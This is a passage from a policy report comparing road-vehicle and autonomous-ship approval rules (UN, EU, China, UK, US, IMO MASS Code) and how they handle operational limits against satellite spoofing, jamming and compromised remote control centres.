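Without a change in the law, manufacturers can give each attack limit one identifier, such as POS-07 in the earlier ship example, and use it in both the safety case and the R155 risk assessment. The safety case would contain the threshold, the response and the tests. The risk assessment would list the limit as the treatment for spoofing and contain the attacker model. A change to either file would then prompt a review of the other, and an assessor could follow the limit from one approval to the next.

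### The European Union

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the manufacturer's SMS, traffic scenario parameters, criteria for assessing the safety concept and simulation results, and the data manufacturers must report once vehicles are in use (recitals, EUR-Lex). Annex II contains the technical requirements, and Annex III sets out how authorities or their technical services assess them. A European Commission expert group (2025) has published guidance on interpreting the requirements.

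The latest amendment adds automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a space after the passengers have left. Valet parking systems must meet a new Annex V as well as Annex II, according to EUR-Lex. Their ODD can be narrow because a car park has walls and few visitors. But if equipment in the building guides the car, anyone who can alter that equipment's messages can steer the car. In that case, the car park operator is also another company outside the manufacturer's control, so the UK's point about operators under R155 applies here too.

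R155 is compulsory for new cars in the EU, so an automated vehicle has to pass both assessments. The EU arrangement resembles the UN one, and according to Inside Global Tech, the EU is likely to incorporate R185 into its approval system soon after adoption. Manufacturers will probably have to translate their ODD descriptions into the UN terms.

### China

China has gone furthest in standardising the form of the declaration. Under GB/T 45312-2025, a national standard for the operating conditions of automated driving, the manufacturer declares each listed condition as allowed or not allowed. An assessor can therefore compare two vehicles line by line and see any entry the manufacturer has left blank. The standard is recommended, not mandatory, as the "/T" in its number indicates.

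A yes-or-no entry is less suitable for an attack. If a manufacturer listed "satellite spoofing" as "not allowed", it would be assuming that no attacker is present, and if it listed spoofing as "allowed", it would be claiming to withstand every kind. A better entry would set a limit that an assessor can test, such as "disagreement between satellite position and lidar position of up to 2 m for up to 5 seconds: allowed" (the figures are illustrative), and state the response to a larger disagreement.

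China addresses attacks on vehicles in GB 44495-2024, its mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Like R155, it sets requirements for both the manufacturer's management system and the vehicle. It covers external connections, communication, software updates and data. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

China also published a mandatory safety standard for ADS, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems in new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and in all types a year later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that if the human does not take over, a Level 3 system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes while doing so. This is more specific than aiming for a safe place, and it means the fallback needs a reliable view of the next lane, which an attack on the sensors could take away.

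### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain separates approval of the vehicle from permission for it to drive itself. The Vehicle Certification Agency handles type approval, including R155. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can then authorise a vehicle as self-driving in particular locations and circumstances, which serve much the same purpose as an ODD. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. The UK has raised several of the gaps described above in the UN groups, so its own authorisation rules would be an obvious place to close them first.

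In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government does not approve vehicle types before sale. No federal safety standard for ADS is in force. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, helped draft the GTR. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin incorporating some or all of an adopted GTR, or to notify WP.29 in writing why it cannot.

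The Alliance supported adopting the GTR but argued that much of it does not fit American law. Federal standards have to be objective and measurable, which a safety case is not, and NHTSA has no authority to review one before a vehicle goes on sale. The Alliance suggested a separate regulation under which manufacturers would document their safety cases and NHTSA would audit them. Under that approach, no outside assessor would check an attack limit until the vehicle was on the road.

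For now, NHTSA relies on incident reports and voluntary guidance. In 2026 it moved to renew and shorten its reporting requirements for automated vehicles, which NHTSA says is meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on information critical to safety. On 31 July it invited comments on new guidance for ADS. The guidance has fifteen possible chapters, on subjects such as safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders, but none mentions cybersecurity or deliberate attack in its title. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so there is time to propose such a chapter.

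The last table compares the rules. "None known" in the fourth column means that we found no published requirement to connect individual ODD limits with the analysis of attacks.

| Rules | Must the ODD be declared? | Must attacks be analysed? | Must the two be linked, limit by limit? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185, with R155 | Yes, once R185 is in force | Yes, under R155 | None known; draft reporting guidance refers to R155 | Approval authority, possibly a different one for each certificate |
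| GTR No. 26 | Yes, where a country adopts it | Cybersecurity included; details depend on national law | None known | Whoever national law appoints |
| EU 2022/1426, with R155 | Yes | Yes, under R155 | None known | Approval authority or its technical service |
| China | Yes; GB/T 45312-2025 gives a condition-by-condition form | Yes, under GB 44495-2024 | None known | Industry ministry, using test laboratories |
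| UK | Yes, as locations and circumstances for authorisation | Yes, for an R155 approval | None known | Vehicle Certification Agency for the type; government for authorisation |
| US, federal | No | No binding rule | No | Manufacturer before sale; NHTSA afterwards |

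## What approval rules for autonomous ships require

The road rules cover the ODD in one approval and the analysis of attacks in another. For ships, the MASS Code covers both, at least in outline. IMO adopted the non-mandatory Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). It is goal-based, so it describes what a ship should achieve and leaves the method to the applicant.

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, but not to warships or high-speed cargo craft. IMO invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to ships below 500 gross tons. The 12-metre harbour bus described earlier carries passengers, so its designers would have to rely on national rules.

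A ship gets its MASS Safety Certificate from its flag state (the country that registers it) or from a class society acting for that state. Class societies set technical rules for ships and inspect them. The applicant starts with a concept of operations, a document that describes the ship, its intended use and its operational envelope. Each ROC also needs a certificate for every ship it operates. This avoids a gap in the road rules, where the manufacturer's security analysis can leave out the company that operates the vehicles.

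To be approved, an autonomous ship must reach the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". This is a weak benchmark for spoofing, because interference affected thousands of conventional ships in 2025 and 2026. An assessor could instead compare the ship with an alert crew, who would check the displayed position against the radar and the view from the bridge.

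### From a system's ODD to a contingency plan

Under paragraph 8.3.2, the applicant should base each system's ODD on a risk assessment. The design documents should list the conditions in which the system operates safely, its foreseeable malfunctions, the extent of human interaction and the requirements for activating it. Activation requirements are useful against attack. For example, one could prevent autonomous navigation from starting in a channel until the ship's satellite position and radar fix agree.

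A ship can remain within its envelope when one of its systems leaves its ODD. Paragraphs 8.3.3 to 8.5 describe what happens next, and the table applies them to a ship in a narrow channel.

| Situation | Status under the Code | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position and radar fix agree | Normal operation | Continue |
| Satellite position is unusable, and the envelope allows the ship to finish the passage by radar | Degraded state | Continue by radar |
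| Satellite position is unusable, and the envelope requires both sources | Outside the envelope | Enter a predefined fallback state, such as proceeding slowly by radar to wider water |
| Radar fails too, and the ship cannot stay in any fallback state | Beyond fallback | Activate a contingency plan, such as calling a tug |
| Satellite position is false, and nobody has noticed | Possibly an unsafe state | None |

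The second and third rows describe the same event and differ only in how the applicant wrote the envelope. A wide envelope can help, because an attacker could easily stop a ship that goes into fallback whenever it loses a sensor. But an applicant could also widen the envelope on paper to avoid designing a fallback. An assessor should therefore check whether a ship in a degraded state could still cope if the attacker disabled another system.

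IMO wants each fallback state to be risk-assessed and testable, and none should create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Holding position and proceeding to an anchorage are not independent if both rely on satellite position, because one transmitter can disrupt both.

Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets its ODD. A satellite receiver alone may be unable to do this during spoofing. The applicant can partly solve this by writing the ODD for the whole positioning function, including the comparison with radar, instead of for the receiver.

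Under the chapter on alerts, the ship should alert its operators when a critical system is about to exceed its ODD, and again when it does. In the earlier channel example, where the limit is a disagreement of 30 m, the first alert could come at 20 m. IMO also classes an abnormal situation that affects several autonomous ships as an alarm, the more urgent type of alert. An ROC that watches six ships could then recognise regional jamming sooner than six separate crews.

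### Where the operational envelope came from

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) addresses the problem that an owner who moves an autonomous ship to another route might have to pay for much of its approval again. The paper reviewed guidelines from Norway's maritime authority and five class societies, and all but one tied approval to a particular area.

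The division of work between people and automation was added to the ODD for ships because ships were expected to keep sharing control with people, while cars were expected to drive without human help. A large ship can justify the cost of a control centre, and it usually moves slowly enough for an operator to step in. Automation also can't reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do.

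Their envelope has two parts. The first is a state space, O, which contains every combination of outside conditions and technical conditions on board that the ship is designed for. The designer builds it from use cases, such as sheltered transit or berthing:

O = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₙ

The second part is the function mapping, which assigns tasks to people or automation. For each function, such as navigation, the designer divides O into regions that cover it without overlapping, so every state has exactly one arrangement for that function. For a round trip between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim, Rødseth and colleagues reduced 20 legs and port operations to six use cases and eight function mappings.

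Each function also has its own deadline for the operator to respond, and the ship's overall deadline is the shortest of these. If automation can manage the engines for 30 minutes but navigation for only three, the operator has three minutes to respond.

The mapping is unambiguous only if the ship correctly identifies its state. Suppose the operator has to assist in dense traffic near the port, while automation navigates alone in open water. A spoofer who makes the ship appear to be in open water may cause it to navigate without the operator's help. The ship would also overestimate how long the operator has to return, so an operator who relied on that deadline might return too late.

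Rødseth and colleagues use a subset test to simplify approval for a new route. If every new use case lies within an approved one, the new state space lies within the old one (O₂ ⊆ O₁), and the earlier approval should still be valid. The owner checks this by comparing the ranges of variables such as wave height, traffic density and depth under the keel.

This test can miss attacks. A new route near Copenhagen, where Raymaker and colleagues found a hotspot of apparent spoofing, could have the same waves, traffic and depth as a Norwegian fjord, so it would pass unless the state space has a variable for interference. The designer could add one, such as "longest expected loss of satellite position: 4 minutes". A route where interference typically lasts 40 minutes would then fall outside the envelope.

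IMO kept the area. Under paragraph 8.3.1.2, the envelope should contain:

- the ship's functions, states and uses
- the area of operation, with its radio coverage and traffic
- environmental limits
- operational limits for each mode of operation
- the division of tasks between people and systems
- any other factor with a significant impact on operations

This list does not mention attacks, although its last item could cover them. Keeping the area in the envelope helps security, because an owner who changes the area has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment and can look at local interference again. It is harder to deal with interference that changes while the area stays the same. In 2026, interference in the Gulf rose within days for ships that had not changed their routes. Paragraph 6.4.2 calls for reassessment when an initial assumption changes in a way that alters the concept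 of operations, so the applicant should state the assumed level of interference in the concept of operations. Otherwise, a war could make the assumption false without triggering a review.

The term "operational envelope" spread before the theory behind it was settled. The American Bureau of Shipping, a class society, already asked for one in 2020, but its version included the operating area. Government delegates at the International Maritime Organization agreed on the term in June 2023, according to *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, a position paper by the International Association of Classification Societies.

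Lloyd's Register proposed a refined version in a 2025 report written with the University of Warwick. It extends the ODD to include the configurations of the ship's systems, the transitions between states and the allocation of tasks to people and automation. The transitions deserve attention in a security review because an attacker could jam the link during the minute when control passes from the ship to the ROC, even if the ship would be safe before and after the handover.

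### How attacks appear in the Code

Several provisions of the Code deal with attacks, although the words "jamming" and "spoofing" appear nowhere in it. The last column of this table shows what each provision leaves the applicant to decide.

| Event | What IMO calls for | What the applicant still has to set |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident (7.8) | Assess it as a hazard | Which incidents, and how capable an attacker |
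| Unauthorized access (9.8) | Build measures against security and cyber risks into the ship and the ROC | Which measures, and how strong |
| Compromised ROC (12.4.3) | Detect the breach early, isolate the ROC, then enter fallback or take control elsewhere | How quickly each step has to happen |
| Physical attack, cyber intrusion or interference (12.5) | Have means to detect it | What to measure, the threshold and the longest delay |
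| Communication lost after a security incident (12.6) | Enter fallback and stay there until secure communication returns | How the ship recognises a security incident, and how long it can wait |
| Altered or forged data on the link (17.2.10) | Protect the data and accept them only from authenticated sources | What to do with false data from a genuine source |

Paragraph 7.8 lists cyber incidents alongside fire, component damage and electric shock. The next paragraph is more useful for setting limits because it calls for measures against both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. GNSS interference fits this description, since it can disturb a ship's position, clock and AIS together. After the interference of 2025 and 2026, an applicant could hardly call it unforeseeable.

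IMO wants these measures to consist mainly of independent layers, in proportion to the risk. A second satellite receiver would not be an independent layer against spoofing. The Code also lists STPA as one suitable risk assessment method, which the applicant can use to trace how a false position leads to a dangerous rudder order, as in the earlier example.

The most detailed instructions concern a compromised remote operations centre (ROC). A separate mechanism should isolate the ROC from the ship and end its control. The ship then enters a predefined fallback state, or someone takes control from another place, possibly on board. Communication with the original ROC should resume only after someone has confirmed that it is secure.

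This is close to the response worked out earlier for a stolen operator account, except that the Code sets no time limits, so the applicant has to show that isolation happens soon enough for the waters in the envelope. An attacker could also exploit the mechanism by sending a false report that the ROC is compromised, which may cause the ship to drop its genuine operator. The report therefore needs its own authentication, and the backup control station should not share passwords with the first.

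Anchoring creates a similar problem. The IMO wants people ashore or the ship itself to be able to drop anchor during fallback and in emergencies. An attacker who controls the remote operations centre could drop the anchor over an undersea cable, unless the ship checks such orders against its chart.

The required response to lost communication depends on the cause. If an ordinary fault breaks the link, paragraph 17.2.9 calls for fallback only when necessary. If the loss follows a security incident, paragraph 12.6 calls for fallback in any case. But a jammed link can look like poor coverage. The applicant could treat both losses the same way, or treat the loss as hostile when the ship's satellite-derived position also becomes doubtful. If the ship enters fallback whenever it loses the link, an attacker with a jammer can easily stop it.

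Paragraph 12.5 comes closest to requiring detection of jamming and spoofing. Under it, the ship should have means to detect "cyber intrusion or interference". Read narrowly, that phrase could cover only interference with computers, though a broader reading would include false radio signals. An applicant who adopts the narrow reading still has to detect an ODD exit under paragraph 8.3.2.2, so the choice of reading matters little if the ODD limits position error. If the ODD has no such limit, the ship may not need a spoofing alarm under the narrow reading.

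These detection provisions are in the chapter on maritime security, which supplements the existing international rules on ship security assessments and plans. The operating limits are in the concept of operations. A security officer and a navigation engineer could therefore each write a correct document without checking it against the other's. As with the two road approvals, a shared identifier for each attack limit would let an assessor trace that limit through both documents.

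### The annexes and the certificate

Annex 1 describes the documents for each stage of approval. The verification and validation plan, in which the applicant explains how to test the autonomous functions, is the most important for attacks. It should take into account the cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components, as well as "incorrect and unexpected inputs", including their sequence and timing. A spoofed position is an incorrect input, and a replayed recording of a signal is an input at the wrong time, so an authority can ask for tests of both without any change to the Code.

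Simulation may support these tests but should not replace full-scale testing. Broadcasting false satellite signals at sea could endanger other ships, so a test team could feed the signals into the ship's own receiver by cable during a sea trial. This would test the alarm, the autopilot and the remote operators together, but not an antenna that checks the direction signals come from.

Annex 2 gives a framework for the concept of operations. Its examples of limits include wind, visibility, currents and traffic density (for instance, a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles). "Security" appears once among the examples, in a list of factors for radio coverage, along with latency and bandwidth. An applicant could follow the whole framework without mentioning satellite interference.

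The certificate comes with a record that has fields for environmental, geographical, operational and other limits, and for the conditions that trigger fallback and contingency plans. The channel limit from the earlier example (POS-07), whose values are illustrative, fits this form.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Geographical limitations | Enter only channels with at least 100 m of clear water on either side of the track |
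| Other limitations | Satellite position and radar fix must agree before entry; do not enter if the port has reported jamming |
| Fallback: conditions of entry | Disagreement of more than 30 m for 60 seconds, or 60 m at any time |
| Fallback: response | Stop using satellite position and continue by radar at the lowest speed that allows steering, until the ship reaches wider water |
| Contingency: conditions of activation | No usable radar fix during fallback |
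| Contingency: actions | Escort tug takes over steering; ROC informs the traffic authority |

An inspector who boards the ship could compare this entry with the settings in the navigation software. The locks and login controls that the entry relies on belong in the security plan, where fewer people can read them. The applicant can put the channel limit in the record because it remains safe even when an attacker knows the thresholds.

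### Cyber rules outside the Code

The Code refers in a footnote to class society requirements for more specific cybersecurity rules. UR E26 covers the cyber resilience of the ship as a whole, and UR E27 covers that of individual systems and equipment. Both apply to ships with building contracts signed since July 2024, whether or not they are autonomous. A third requirement, UR E22, covers computer-based systems in general.

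These rules help with attacks that controls outside the ODD have to handle, such as software tampering. The owner can cite E27 for the security of a radar unit and E26 for the separation of onboard networks. The rules do little against spoofing, since a receiver that meets every access-control rule could still report that the ship is inland.

IACS considers the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships. It is preparing recommendations on risk assessment methods and on communications and remote connectivity, and has a working group on autonomous navigation, connectivity and cybersecurity. A standard test of a jammed link would suit the recommendation on connectivity.

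Governments may also write a separate maritime cyber code. The IMO's safety committee agreed in 2025 that such a code should be goal-based and non-mandatory. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 50th session* (2026) contains a detailed proposal from the EU and its member states for a code that would cover essential computer-based systems on ships, in port facilities and in the connections between them. Covering ports as well as ships would be valuable for an autonomous ship that takes its berth assignment, tug booking or interference warnings from a port's computers.

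The European Commission cites the increase in GPS jamming and spoofing as one reason for the code. It describes cyber risks mainly as weaknesses in computer-based systems, such as outdated software and poor passwords, so the drafters would have to state whether a false radio signal counts as a cyber risk. Under the proposed timetable, a group would rank the hazards in 2026, governments would agree on the structure and goals in 2027, and the code would be ready for approval in 2028.

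According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), ships will be able to use a newer radio system called VDES instead of AIS, under rules expected to take effect on 1 January 2028. VDES is designed to authenticate messages, which should make it harder to fake the presence of a ship but no harder to mislead a real ship about its own position.

### Criticism of the cyber coverage

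Friedman (2026), a specialist in the law of the sea, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the Code mentions cybersecurity without considering it in depth. Friedman also objects that the Code deals mostly with risks to autonomous ships and too little with risks they create for others. For example, a ship's sensors might inadvertently collect information about a coastal state, or its systems might interfere with that state's communications. Either could cause the ship to lose its right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross territorial waters.

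Friedman worked from an advanced draft, before the final text was public. The adopted Code addresses some of the criticism. Its steps for a compromised ROC are fairly detailed, and its fallback provisions are meant to protect other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. The point about information gathering still applies, because the adopted text mentions illicit observation only as a risk to people, property or operations on board.

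The criticism also matters for the envelope because an attacker who takes over an autonomous ship may harm the coast and nearby ships more than the ship's owner. Limits based on a risk assessment that counts only damage to the ship would be too wide near an oil terminal or a crowded anchorage. The resolution that adopted the Code lets governments apply additional safety measures in their own waters, so a coastal state could set a stricter interference limit there.

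Friedman sees a further contradiction between autonomy and human oversight. Under the Code, a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, and operators should always be able to take over. An attack on the link can prevent them from taking over a ship with nobody on board. The Code provides for fallback in this case, so during prolonged jamming the ship's safety depends on a response that people chose before the voyage.

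### The path to a mandatory code

The next step is an experience-building phase, in which governments collect evidence from using the Code. As of early December 2026, the IMO's safety committee was due to discuss the framework for this phase at its next session, from 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). In *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the U.S. Coast Guard says it expects the committee to finalise the framework at that session.

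The IMO plans to develop the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. These dates may change. In 2021 and 2022, the IMO's committees were aiming for a non-mandatory code in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028.

Making the present text mandatory would not by itself produce attack limits, because a flag state could enforce the cybersecurity sentence in paragraph 9.8 and still approve a ship with no threshold for a false position. Two small additions would change this: interference in the list of envelope contents, and false position signals in the list of inputs to test.

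The U.S. Coast Guard describes the experience-building phase as a way to identify amendments supported by evidence, so the case for these additions depends on what governments report. Useful data would include how long each ship lost its satellite position, how far its position sources differed, how many alarms were false and how each fallback ended. Owners should save these records promptly, because the Code calls for ships to keep logged data for only 30 days.

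## What an authority can verify, and what it cannot

An assessor can check part of the ship's channel limit, POS-07, in an afternoon. For example, a technician can feed in a false satellite position and time the alarm. But the limit also depends on the attacker being unable to alter the radar, and no instrument can measure that.

### Four kinds of claim

Before reading the evidence, the assessor can sort the claims in an ODD by how each one can be checked.

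| What the assessor can do | Road example | Ship example | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure it directly | The shuttle's top speed is 20 km/h | The alarm sounds after a disagreement of more than 30 m for 60 seconds | The claim is true of the version measured |
| Test it against a named attack | A car at 30 km/h stops in time if an attack hides an obstacle for up to 1.5 seconds | The ship stays in the channel if its false position drifts at up to 0.5 m/s | The system survived those attempts |
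| Audit the process behind it | The manufacturer reviews newly published attacks every month | The operating company closes an ROC account on the day its holder leaves | The company followed its procedure in the records sampled |
| Record it as an assumption, because no check can verify it | No pattern can hide an obstacle for longer than 1.5 seconds | No attacker can shift the satellite position and the radar fix together | Only that nobody has yet shown the assessor a counterexample |

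A process audit gives weaker evidence than a test, because a company can follow a poor procedure perfectly. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) relies partly on such audits. The assessor can learn more by choosing one recently published attack and tracing it through the company's files, from the first report to the decision about the vehicle.

Testing cannot verify the claim in the last row. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that no observation can show a system to be secure, because the attack that breaks it may not have happened yet, although one successful attack shows that it is insecure. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the password was strong. In the same way, fifteen years at sea without incident would not prove that a ship resists spoofing.

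Herley also separates assumptions about what attackers can do from assumptions about what they cannot do. POS-07 contains both, starting with the assumption that the attacker has a transmitter within range. If that is wrong, the limit is stricter than necessary and nothing will ever reveal the mistake. POS-07 also assumes that the attacker cannot alter the radar. If that is wrong, a successful attack will reveal it, possibly by running the ship aground. The assessor should therefore spend most of the available time checking assumptions about what attackers cannot do.

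*Guarantees in Security* describes a proposal for general laws of security that would predict the consequences of design choices across technologies and attacks. An assessor could use such laws to infer from a design how well it would resist new attacks. Without them, an applicant can at best give a reason, an owner and a date for each assumption.

### Publishing a limit

Publishing a threshold can help attackers, but keeping it secret may not work for long. Suppose a manufacturer keeps a model's threshold secret, and it lies between 0 and 100 m. Someone who owns that model can find the threshold to within a metre in seven attempts by trying an offset of 50 m, then 25 or 75 m, and continuing to halve the range.

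The assessor should therefore recalculate each limit assuming the attacker knows it. POS-07 passes because a ship held 29 m off its track is still in clear water. If a limit is safe only while it stays secret, the applicant should redesign it.

Other details should stay confidential, such as unrepaired weaknesses and the layout of the locked equipment room. Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, offers a precedent. Applicants write a "security target" that states what the product protects and against which threats, and Eurosmart (2025), an industry association, wants authorities to publish only sanitised versions of these documents.

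An ODD could likewise have a public version with the conditions, thresholds and responses, and a confidential annex with the attack paths and test evidence. But outside researchers couldn't check the annex for mistakes, and the two documents could become inconsistent unless they share identifiers and version numbers.

### Confidential evidence and missing skills

Even an assessor with full access may not know what to look for. In *Certifying for Operate Safely*, Baker and Balfour describe how the Royal Navy certified a Pacific 24 boat fitted with an autonomy package. In October 2023, the naval authority approved it for uncrewed, remotely controlled experiments in limited areas. The safety case for such a boat needs evidence that it can prevent intrusion and hostile takeover, and that someone can make it harmless if a takeover cannot be reversed. But naval architects, marine engineers and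 safety managers usually do this work, and Baker and Balfour ask what these specialists know about cybersecurity.

*A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) finds that assurance frameworks for autonomous ships do not fully address machine learning and cybersecurity.

For road vehicles, the draft of R185 set competence requirements for approval authorities. Switzerland asked whether these also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval, and the UK replied that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). A country that accepts the approval therefore depends on the competence of the authority that granted it.

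R155 has a partial remedy. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the authority uploads its cybersecurity information to a shared database at least 14 days before a first approval, and other authorities have 14 days to comment. They see it again if the assessment methods or criteria change, but a manufacturer could loosen one threshold without changing either. Two weeks is also a short time to find a bad assumption in someone else's risk assessment.

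A better remedy is to pair the vehicle or ship specialist with an independent security laboratory, which can read the most sensitive files on the applicant's premises. Under the EU's Common Criteria scheme, laboratories write a report with findings, verdicts and justifications, according to EUR-Lex. The justifications let an authority question the laboratory's reasoning, which it couldn't do with only a pass mark. Using a laboratory costs money and takes time. The authority should choose the laboratory, because one that depends on the applicant for work has a reason to be lenient.

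The applicant may still withhold evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, associations of carmakers and suppliers proposed in June 2026 that an authority be allowed to refuse a vehicle's R155 approval if the authority receives too little information about a management system that another authority certified. The same rule would suit an application that states an attack limit without its attacker model.

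### When a claim should expire

Attackers keep learning after the authority has signed the certificate. Common Criteria certificates once had unlimited validity. According to SOG-IS's *Certificate validity*, a buyer or regulator could not tell whether an old certificate was still meaningful, because attackers' know-how and the product's surroundings had changed. Certificates under the EU scheme are valid for five years (k-candidate, 2025, *eucc cra*).

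Five years is too long to rely on an assumption about what spoofers cannot do, though it may be reasonable for a measured top speed if the vehicle doesn't change. An authority could review the assumptions every year, and sooner if someone publishes an attack on the same receiver or interference lasts longer than the limits allow. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, argues more generally that hazard identification has to continue throughout the life of an autonomous ship.

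A failed review does not have to end the whole service. According to the European Commission, if reassessment of a Common Criteria product fails, the certification body should withdraw the certificate and may issue a new one with a different scope. A ship could likewise lose its approval for narrow channels but keep it for open water. The authority should agree on these narrower limits in advance, including what a ship may do if its approval expires during a voyage.

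Annual reviews take up the time of scarce specialists, and someone has to be available to answer their questions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 Germany asked what happens to vehicle safety when a manufacturer shuts down and can't meet its duties after deployment. If nobody can review an attack limit, the authority may have to let it lapse, and owners would lose automated driving through no fault of their own.

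### Updates that change a limit without touching it

POS-07 uses 95 m of the 100 m of clear water, including 30 m for the recovery manoeuvre. Suppose an update makes the autopilot turn more gently, so the manoeuvre takes 40 m. The total becomes 105 m, and the limit is unsafe even though nobody has changed the threshold.

The assessor should ask for a list of the components each limit depends on, and the manufacturer should repeat the worst recorded attack after changing any of them. Because this testing could delay an urgent security repair, the authority could allow the repair at once, provided the ship enters only wider channels until the tests are complete.

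UN rules for road vehicles use software identification numbers to link a vehicle's software to its approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese proposal of November 2026 would make these numbers easy to read through the standard diagnostic port. An inspector could then check whether a shuttle runs the approved version, as long as the number covers everything that affects the shuttle's attack limits, including the file that contains those limits.

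Improvements need review too. Eurosmart objects that the EU scheme's definition of a major change covers only negative effects, and wants it to include any significant change that affects assurance. The broader definition makes sense for an ODD. For example, a more sensitive spoofing alarm may cause more false stops and make it easier for an attacker to stop a fleet, even though it looks like an improvement.

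### Telling an attack from a fault

After a shuttle leaves its route, the log may contain the same wrong position whether the cause was a spoofer, a reflected signal or a damaged antenna. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that driving systems built from a single AI model make root causes harder to find because their decisions are hard to see into and reproduce. If the same camera images don't produce the same mistake twice, investigators may be unable to tell whether a doctored sign caused it.

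Some useful records may not exist. In the same month, the UK listed the recording of remote termination among the items missing from the new ADS rules. If a thief stopped a fleet with a stolen operator account, investigators would need to know which account sent the command and when. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a new UN group on event data recorders, which first met on 30 November 2026, has proposed terms of reference that include recorders for automated vehicles and data that survive a post-crash fire.

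Evidence of an attack can also lie outside the vehicle. For the *MSC Antonia*, the strongest evidence of spoofing came from other ships' tracks. If five robotaxi companies each recorded one unexplained position jump on the same street in a month, each could reasonably blame a faulty receiver, but someone who saw all five reports would suspect a transmitter.

Companies should therefore report unexplained effects, such as a disagreement between position sources, without waiting to establish the cause. The authority can classify the cause as an attack, a fault or unknown, and should keep it as unknown until there is evidence of an attack or a fault. If the authority counts only confirmed attacks, it will underestimate how many occur.

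Competitors have to trust one another before they pool reports. The European Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for sharing data from vehicles in service, and a formal process for feeding findings into the review of an approval. ETSC's *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* calls for an EU agency that would collect such data, investigate serious collisions independently and publish the results. Published details can help attackers repeat a successful method, so the agency might have to withhold some of them until manufacturers have fixed the weakness.

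### Vague limits and strict limits

A limit as vague as "resilient to foreseeable interference" is easy for almost any ship to pass because an assessor has nothing to measure. Tests don't help unless people have agreed on what counts as passing. According to Baker and Balfour, the navy's experimenters had success criteria for their trial of the Pacific 24, but the regulators who watched it had no specific criteria. Class certificates for uncrewed vessels focused on whether a vessel starts and stops on command and didn't cover stopping distance.

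Limits can also be too strict. The boat's approval for uncrewed use covered only experiments in a predefined area, while a crewed frigate can carry more than 120 people at over 20 knots in very heavy seas. Baker and Balfour ask whether regulators demand more from autonomous vessels because they distrust such vessels. Both engineers work on the navy's side of the process, so they have an interest in easier approval. Their question is still fair for spoofing, because crewed ships don't reliably withstand it either.

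*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) finds that some countries' rules are strict enough to limit the technology's use, while other countries keep theirs lax to gain a technological lead. Full validation isn't yet possible, and zero risk isn't feasible.

Limits can also accumulate. Herley warns that new attacks can justify adding a security measure but no observation can justify removing one. Measures that are each sufficient on their own can conflict if an authority requires all of them. One rule might require a ship to keep its remote link open at all times, while another requires it to cut the link whenever its position is in doubt. The ship could not obey both during spoofing. If the authority records the reason for each limit, it can remove the limit when that reason no longer applies, for example when the owner replaces a vulnerable receiver.

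The applicant should also state how much useful service each limit would rule out. A shuttle that must stop whenever it loses the satellite signal would stop in every underpass. If it may continue for 20 seconds at 20 km/h, it can travel 111 m, which is enough for most underpasses. The assessor can then weigh this benefit against the risk of letting a jammed shuttle travel the same distance without the signal.

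Barker and colleagues recommend expanding an autonomous ship's operational limits gradually. This works well for waves and traffic, where each month of operation adds evidence, but less well for targeted attacks, because an attacker may ignore a small trial and wait for a valuable cargo. An authority should therefore require new attack tests, as well as a good operating record, before each expansion.

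### What other fields can offer

Common Criteria grades how strong an attacker a product should resist. Evaluators rate the effort, knowledge and resources an attack needs, according to QIMA's *Mapping EUCC to Common Criteria*, and vulnerability analysis has five levels. The general method adds up points for the same five factors as the carmakers' method. A product at level 3 should withstand attacks that score up to 13 points, and one at level 5 should withstand attacks that score up to 24.

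The misleading road sign shows how a certificate can become outdated. In the earlier example, designing the sign scored 14 points on this scale, just beyond what level 3 covers, while printing a copy scored 1. A shuttle vulnerable to the sign could therefore qualify for level 3 until someone published the design, after which it would not qualify even for level 1.

A graded claim would improve on "resists spoofing", and the assessor could compare it across applicants. But the points describe the attacker's effort, not the size of the disturbance. A cheap transmitter might move a ship's reported position by 10 m or by 10 km, so an ODD needs both a grade and a limit in metres. Smartcard evaluators also have shared guidance on rating attacks, which the European Commission updates as threats change. Laboratories would need similar guidance for road signs and ship radar before any two could be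 expected to give the same score.

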